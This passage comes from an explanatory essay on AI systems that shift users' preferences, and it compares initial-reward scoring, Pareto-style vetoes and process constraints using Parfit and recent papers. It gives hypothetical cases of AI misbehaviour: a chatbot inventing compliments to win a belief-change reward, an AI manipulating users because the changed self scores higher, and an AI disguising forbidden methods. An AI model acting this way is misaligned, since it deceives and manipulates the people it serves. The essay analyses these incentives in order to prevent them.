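The third option is to ask after the person has spent some time away from the AI. For Bob, one step is enough, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the AI does nothing. Converting him before the break would cost 110 points and gain nothing. Real influence may last longer than the break. If it has a probability *q* of surviving, the expected net gain over the next period is

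$$90nq - 110$$

If the judgment is renewed every 30 steps, influencing people benefits the AI when the influence has more than about a 4% chance of surviving the break. If it is renewed every seven steps, the chance has to exceed about 17%. Breaks therefore deter influence best when renewals are frequent, but frequent breaks are also more of a nuisance.

Time away can change what people think, as it did for those who gave up Facebook before the 2018 election. But that experiment did not use their later opinions to train anything, and a break removes help that a person may have good reason to value. For Alice, a sensible compromise might be to keep the ban when she first asks for fast food, and lift it if she still wants it lifted after a few days without the assistant's advice. The delay would matter little for a burger, but it could seriously harm her if the old judgment were blocking urgent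 medical care.

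## Can a fixed judgment allow for learning?

A fixed judgment can harm someone who needs to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps serving the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the start. Suppose Charlie believes that his friends secretly dislike him, and prefers replies that agree. The chatbot learns to agree. If Charlie starts to doubt the belief in his tenth session, the chatbot still scores best by telling him it is true.

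Scoring by the preferences Charlie would have had without the chatbot helps only if he would have questioned the belief anyway, but many people go to therapy to make changes they can't make alone.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Scoring an AI by a fixed judgment guards against illegitimate changes but increases the risk that the AI will prevent legitimate ones. To avoid both problems, the AI would have to distinguish between the two kinds of change.

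### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Bob and Diana show why this is difficult, because their stories are mathematically identical. If we replace "natural" with "tired", "influenced" with "energized" and "show conspiracies" with "nudge", Bob's model becomes Diana's.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that any objective that ranks the AI's possible plans from a model, as initial reward does, must rank them the same way in two identical models. If the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, every such objective is wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, because the structure of the model may not reveal the right way to behave even if there is exactly one.

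The argument requires only one pair of cases with the same structure and opposite verdicts, so it can hold even if these two cases call for the same verdict. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may have every right to be left alone. Someone who would leave her on the couch might still want a tutor to encourage a child who hates reading lessons but will later be glad of them.

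Dividing all of Diana's scores by ten would leave every plan in the same place in the ranking. So it isn't enough to say that real scores would be smaller because nobody dislikes a nudge to exercise as much as Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The ranking could change only if the proportions between her scores changed, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that reward learning can measure them accurately enough to rely on.

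A more serious objection is that the models leave out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, and a fuller model would include these facts. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on incomplete models. They answer that developers can't realistically elicit every relevant fact from people, especially as scores. They add that developers may well learn similar scores for cases that differ morally.

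The objection limits the argument, because a formal rule could protect Bob and also nudge Diana if a designer added a variable for whether a person's beliefs are true. But the argument still shows that such a rule needs information beyond the reward functions and how they change, and that someone has to decide which information matters. A designer can do this by hand for two simple stories, but a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody can write a separate rule for every case.

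### Who has authority when a person changes?

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self", but in middle age he does ask for her consent.

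The Russian's wife is in much the same position as an AI that scores its actions by a person's initial preferences. Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold is an exception, because addiction clouds his judgment, but the Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can therefore consider herself bound only if she thinks that the young man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural but expects such cases to be rare. By the same standard, Alice's assistant should usually order the fast food when she lifts her ban, unless a craving is clouding her judgment.

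Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that the reasoning undermines itself. Parfit accepts that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away land that this other self would inherit. The wife may also have become a new self after twenty years, and her earlier promise wouldn't bind that self. If the husband has changed only partly, he keeps some of the young man's memories and character, and so perhaps some of the young man's right to release her from the promise.

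Beck's objection also applies to scoring by initial preferences. The more a person has changed, the easier it is to argue that they can't speak for their earlier self, but the harder it is to justify letting the earlier self's preferences decide how they live now.

Unlike many AI systems, the wife didn't cause her husband's ideals to fade. If she had spent twenty years wearing them down so that he would release her, few people would accept the release as valid. We therefore have good reason to distrust a new judgment that an AI has brought about, even if we don't divide a life into separate selves.

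Parfit also asks whether a desire still gives someone a reason to act once they no longer have it. His answer depends on how they lost it:

| How the desire ended | Example | Does the old desire or judgment still count? |
|---|---|---|
| It was conditional on lasting | Someone wants to swim when the Moon rises, but only if they still want to then | No |
| The person changed their mind about what is worthwhile | Someone who wanted to save Venice decides that it isn't worth saving | Usually not |
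| The person's judgment declined | Poets choose worse and worse selections of their own work | Yes, the earlier judgment deserves more weight |
| It faded without any change in values | Parfit most wanted to be a poet until he was 24, and still thinks poetry worthwhile | Most people would find this hard to believe |

Derek's story belongs in the last row. An AI that makes him a poet treats his old ambition as if it still had full authority. Most people would doubt that it does, even before learning that he hates being a poet.

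A reward function records how strongly a person wants something, but not which row of the table the desire belongs in. Initial reward in effect treats every early desire as one that should still count after the person loses it. Developers could do better by asking people whether they would want a thing even if they later stopped wanting it. Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy theories already applies to the case where he stops objecting to them.

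Parfit's view of values gives only limited support to a fixed judge. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give those future values equal weight if he now thinks them worthless. This supports natural Bob's refusal to count the scores of the conspiracy theorist he might become. But Parfit's rule is to act on the values one currently accepts, which can change over time. It resembles planning with the current reward function more than scoring forever by the first day's values.

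He also considers people who expect to grow wiser. They should trust their later judgment more, but if they could say exactly what they will come to believe and why it is better justified, they would already believe it. Likewise, Charlie can expect to learn something in therapy without being able to put it in his initial score.

Krister Bykvist gives the earlier self even less authority in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He considers someone who would want to be single if married, and married if single. He argues that when you are choosing a life, it doesn't matter how you would have felt about it had you never led it. This counts against using the preferences a person would have had without an AI to judge their life with it. But it also seems to let Bob judge his life as a conspiracy theorist by the views he holds after his conversion, which these designs are meant to prevent.

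L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, both change what people care about and teach them things they could not have known beforehand. An initial score for such an experience is therefore partly a guess. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally work toward values they don't yet fully hold, as when someone takes a music class to learn to love classical music. An AI scored only by what this student enjoys today would play her familiar songs instead. Callard's account applies to people who are trying to change, so it doesn't justify an AI in converting Bob, who isn't.

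The initial judgment may also be a poor standard because of how the person came to hold it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes out of reach are sour. A judgment can be free of the AI's influence and still reflect deprivation. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that makes a similar point about preferences concerning work, care and risk under unequal power.

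Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies that many preferences people form in response to limited options are rational and worth pursuing, particularly if they endorse them on reflection. A runner who takes up chess after an injury isn't necessarily deceiving herself. Designers therefore can't dismiss an early judgment just because circumstances shaped it.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise, which is to choose by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value. The following calculation applies the idea to Bob. Give his starting self a weight of $w$ and the self he is at each step a weight of $1 - w$. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps then scores

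$$-300w + 100(1 - w) = 100 - 400w$$

Doing nothing scores 30, so the AI leaves Bob alone if $w$ is above 0.175. Over very long horizons, the threshold rises to 0.45. Initial reward is the extreme case where $w$ is 1.

The same weights apply to Diana, so any value of $w$ that protects Bob leaves her on the couch. Designers could give Diana's later self more weight than Bob's, but they would need a reason from outside the scores.

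The AI could be scored by the judgment a person would make if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, rather than by the judgment of any of their actual selves. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain this ideal judgment. Nobody can put a real person in that state, and inferring the judgment from ordinary ratings requires knowing how people's errors distort those ratings. Even with an ideal judge, the AI might still push the person away from the ideal, as it does with Derek.

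### Letting the first judgment approve of learning

People could instead say at the start that they want to learn. Charlie might want the chatbot to correct his mistakes, even though he doesn't yet know what they are. This is a preference about his own preferences and beliefs, often called a meta-preference.

The DR-MDP model can't state such a preference directly, because each reward function scores only the situation, the AI's action and the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score changes in the person. Charlie's initial reward function would then have the form

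$$R_{\theta_0}(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are his cognitive states before and after the step. Charlie could give points for a change from a false belief to a true one and take them away for a change in the other direction.

This is attractive because the person authorizes the change in advance, so nobody has to impose a view of what is good for them. Diana could ask for nudges on a day when she feels energetic. Natural Bob could accept new evidence but reject constant exposure to conspiracy theories.

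However, it gives the AI a reason to change the person. Everitt and colleagues' guarantees assumed state-based rewards. For a person, this means that the score doesn't depend on what they come to think. A reward for learning breaks that assumption and restores a path that scoring by an earlier judgment had removed:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

Suppose Charlie gives a chatbot 50 points if he comes to believe, correctly, that his friends like him. Examining the evidence with him has a 60% chance of success, while inventing compliments from his friends has a 90% chance. The honest method would earn 30 points on average and the invented compliments 45, so the chatbot invents them. Charlie could add a penalty for lying, but he would also need penalties for flattery, pressure, and every other method he wouldn't want.

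Charlie could also reward the chatbot for explaining the evidence, whether or not he changes his mind. That score depends only on the AI's action, so the AI no longer gains directly from changing Charlie's beliefs. But the chatbot then gets the same reward for a dull explanation that he ignores as for one that helps him. A good teacher cares whether the student learns, and an AI rewarded for the student's learning has an incentive to influence the student.

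That incentive may be acceptable when outsiders can check both the result and the method, as with arithmetic. It is much riskier when the evidence of success is that the person now agrees.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, which they call ParetoUD, that avoids deciding which version of a person is right. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction:

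$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect the policy to earn. The AI must choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career the AI encouraged, but would still agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI influence Taylor toward either career.

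Step-by-step scoring adds together points from a person's different selves, so it can favor influence that all of them reject. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in one state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. In the other state, the same person gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but influence produces the self who gives higher scores. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximizes real-time reward therefore chooses to influence the person. ParetoUD forbids this influence, and it doesn't require anyone to compare one self's points with another's.

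The main drawback is that the rule often permits only inaction, which always passes. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories and tired Diana vetoes the nudges, so the AI does nothing in either case. Kanwal and Tran raise this objection. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that developers reconsider building an AI that can do nothing every version of its user would welcome. That is reasonable advice about a system meant to entertain people, but it would also count against a therapy chatbot whose client starts out attached to a harmful belief.

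The veto also becomes broader as the AI gets better at changing people. The rule gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could produce under some policy, including policies it would never follow. If the AI could turn Taylor into someone who loved being undecided, that Taylor would veto both careers. A more persuasive AI could therefore have fewer permissible ways to help, even if it never used that ability.

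Requiring unanimity can also fail to protect people. In the case of the man who drinks too little water, Carroll and colleagues find that ParetoUD allows the AI to frighten him. Every version of him would rather drink two units than one. The frightened version worries more, but he would worry just as much if he drank only one unit, so his worry gives him no reason to object. Yet he ends up worse off by the scores he gives at the time. The rule takes into account which outcome each version of him prefers, but not whether becoming a different version would make him better off.

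### Judging how the change came about

Ammann judges a change of values by how it came about, not by the values it produced. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos that a recommender system has chosen. All three end up with the same taste, so if Elsa's change is worse than Daniel's, the reason can't be that loving jazz is bad.

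Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends largely on self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it along the way. Daniel passes this test, Elsa fails it, and Finley falls in between, because the recommender may encourage compulsive viewing but doesn't coerce anyone. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, not a complete account.

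The test allows for learning in a way that no fixed set of preferences can. Charlie can end up with beliefs his earlier self would have rejected, as long as he could question the chatbot and stop at any time. Nobody has to decide in advance what he should conclude.

But self-determination is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good change. Bob could seek out conspiracy theories himself, remain free to stop, and still end up badly misled. And some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be undone. Ammann accepts that the criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out.

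Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI may change people's preferences, one of which is the cap on influence. Two of the others are simple to state formally. *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back on the whole interaction, $\tau$, from their final preferences, $\theta_T$:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

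*Epistemic integrity* requires that the AI not be expected to increase the factual error, $\mathcal{E}$, in any belief, $b$, that shapes the person's preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

*Inner coherence* limits conflict among a person's short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. *Empowerment under uncertainty* means the AI should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

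The table applies these four constraints to one change that seems bad and one that seems good. In the first, an assistant soothes Alice until she no longer cares about her diet. In the second, a chatbot helps Charlie question his belief about his friends.

| Constraint | Alice | Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passes, because her goals no longer conflict with her cravings | May fail, because doubt creates conflict before it resolves any |
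| Reflective endorsement | Passes, because she ends up content | Passes if he is glad he changed |
| Epistemic integrity | Fails if she comes to underestimate the risks to her health | Passes if the evidence is accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Probably fails if poor health limits what she can do later | Probably passes |

Reflective endorsement is the weakest safeguard here, because the AI has already influenced the person who looks back. Bob would also pass this test after his conversion. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the person is asked, and they mention alternatives such as requiring endorsement over a longer period. That would help if the person comes to regret the change later, but not if the influence lasts.

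The inner coherence constraint has a different flaw, because as written it allows an AI to reduce a person's inner conflict either by helping them live up to their values or by weakening those values.

Epistemic integrity is the most useful of the four. It can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories usually make people's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not do so. Kanwal and Tran also found in earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences.

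Still, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and a committed conspiracy theorist will disagree with that decision. The constraint also applies at every step, so it could forbid a teacher from giving a simplified account first and later correcting the small misconception it creates. It deliberately leaves out moral disagreement, so it doesn't settle whether the Russian should keep his land. His ideals could fade without any change in his factual beliefs.

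Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are uniquely correct. They reply to ParetoUD that influence is unavoidable, so developers need some standard for it, even a disputed one. Schools and public health campaigns already deliberately shape what people want.

Process tests create less of an incentive problem if developers use them to forbid methods instead of rewarding approved changes. A rule against lying to Charlie gives the AI no reward for changing his mind. But the AI could still gain by making a forbidden method look acceptable, especially if the test relies on Charlie's report that he changed his mind freely.

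Developers could instead have the conversations reviewed by people the AI hasn't influenced. They would judge how the chatbot treated Charlie, not whether he kept his original beliefs. They could catch invented compliments and pressure, but a transcript alone may not show whether he was free to leave.
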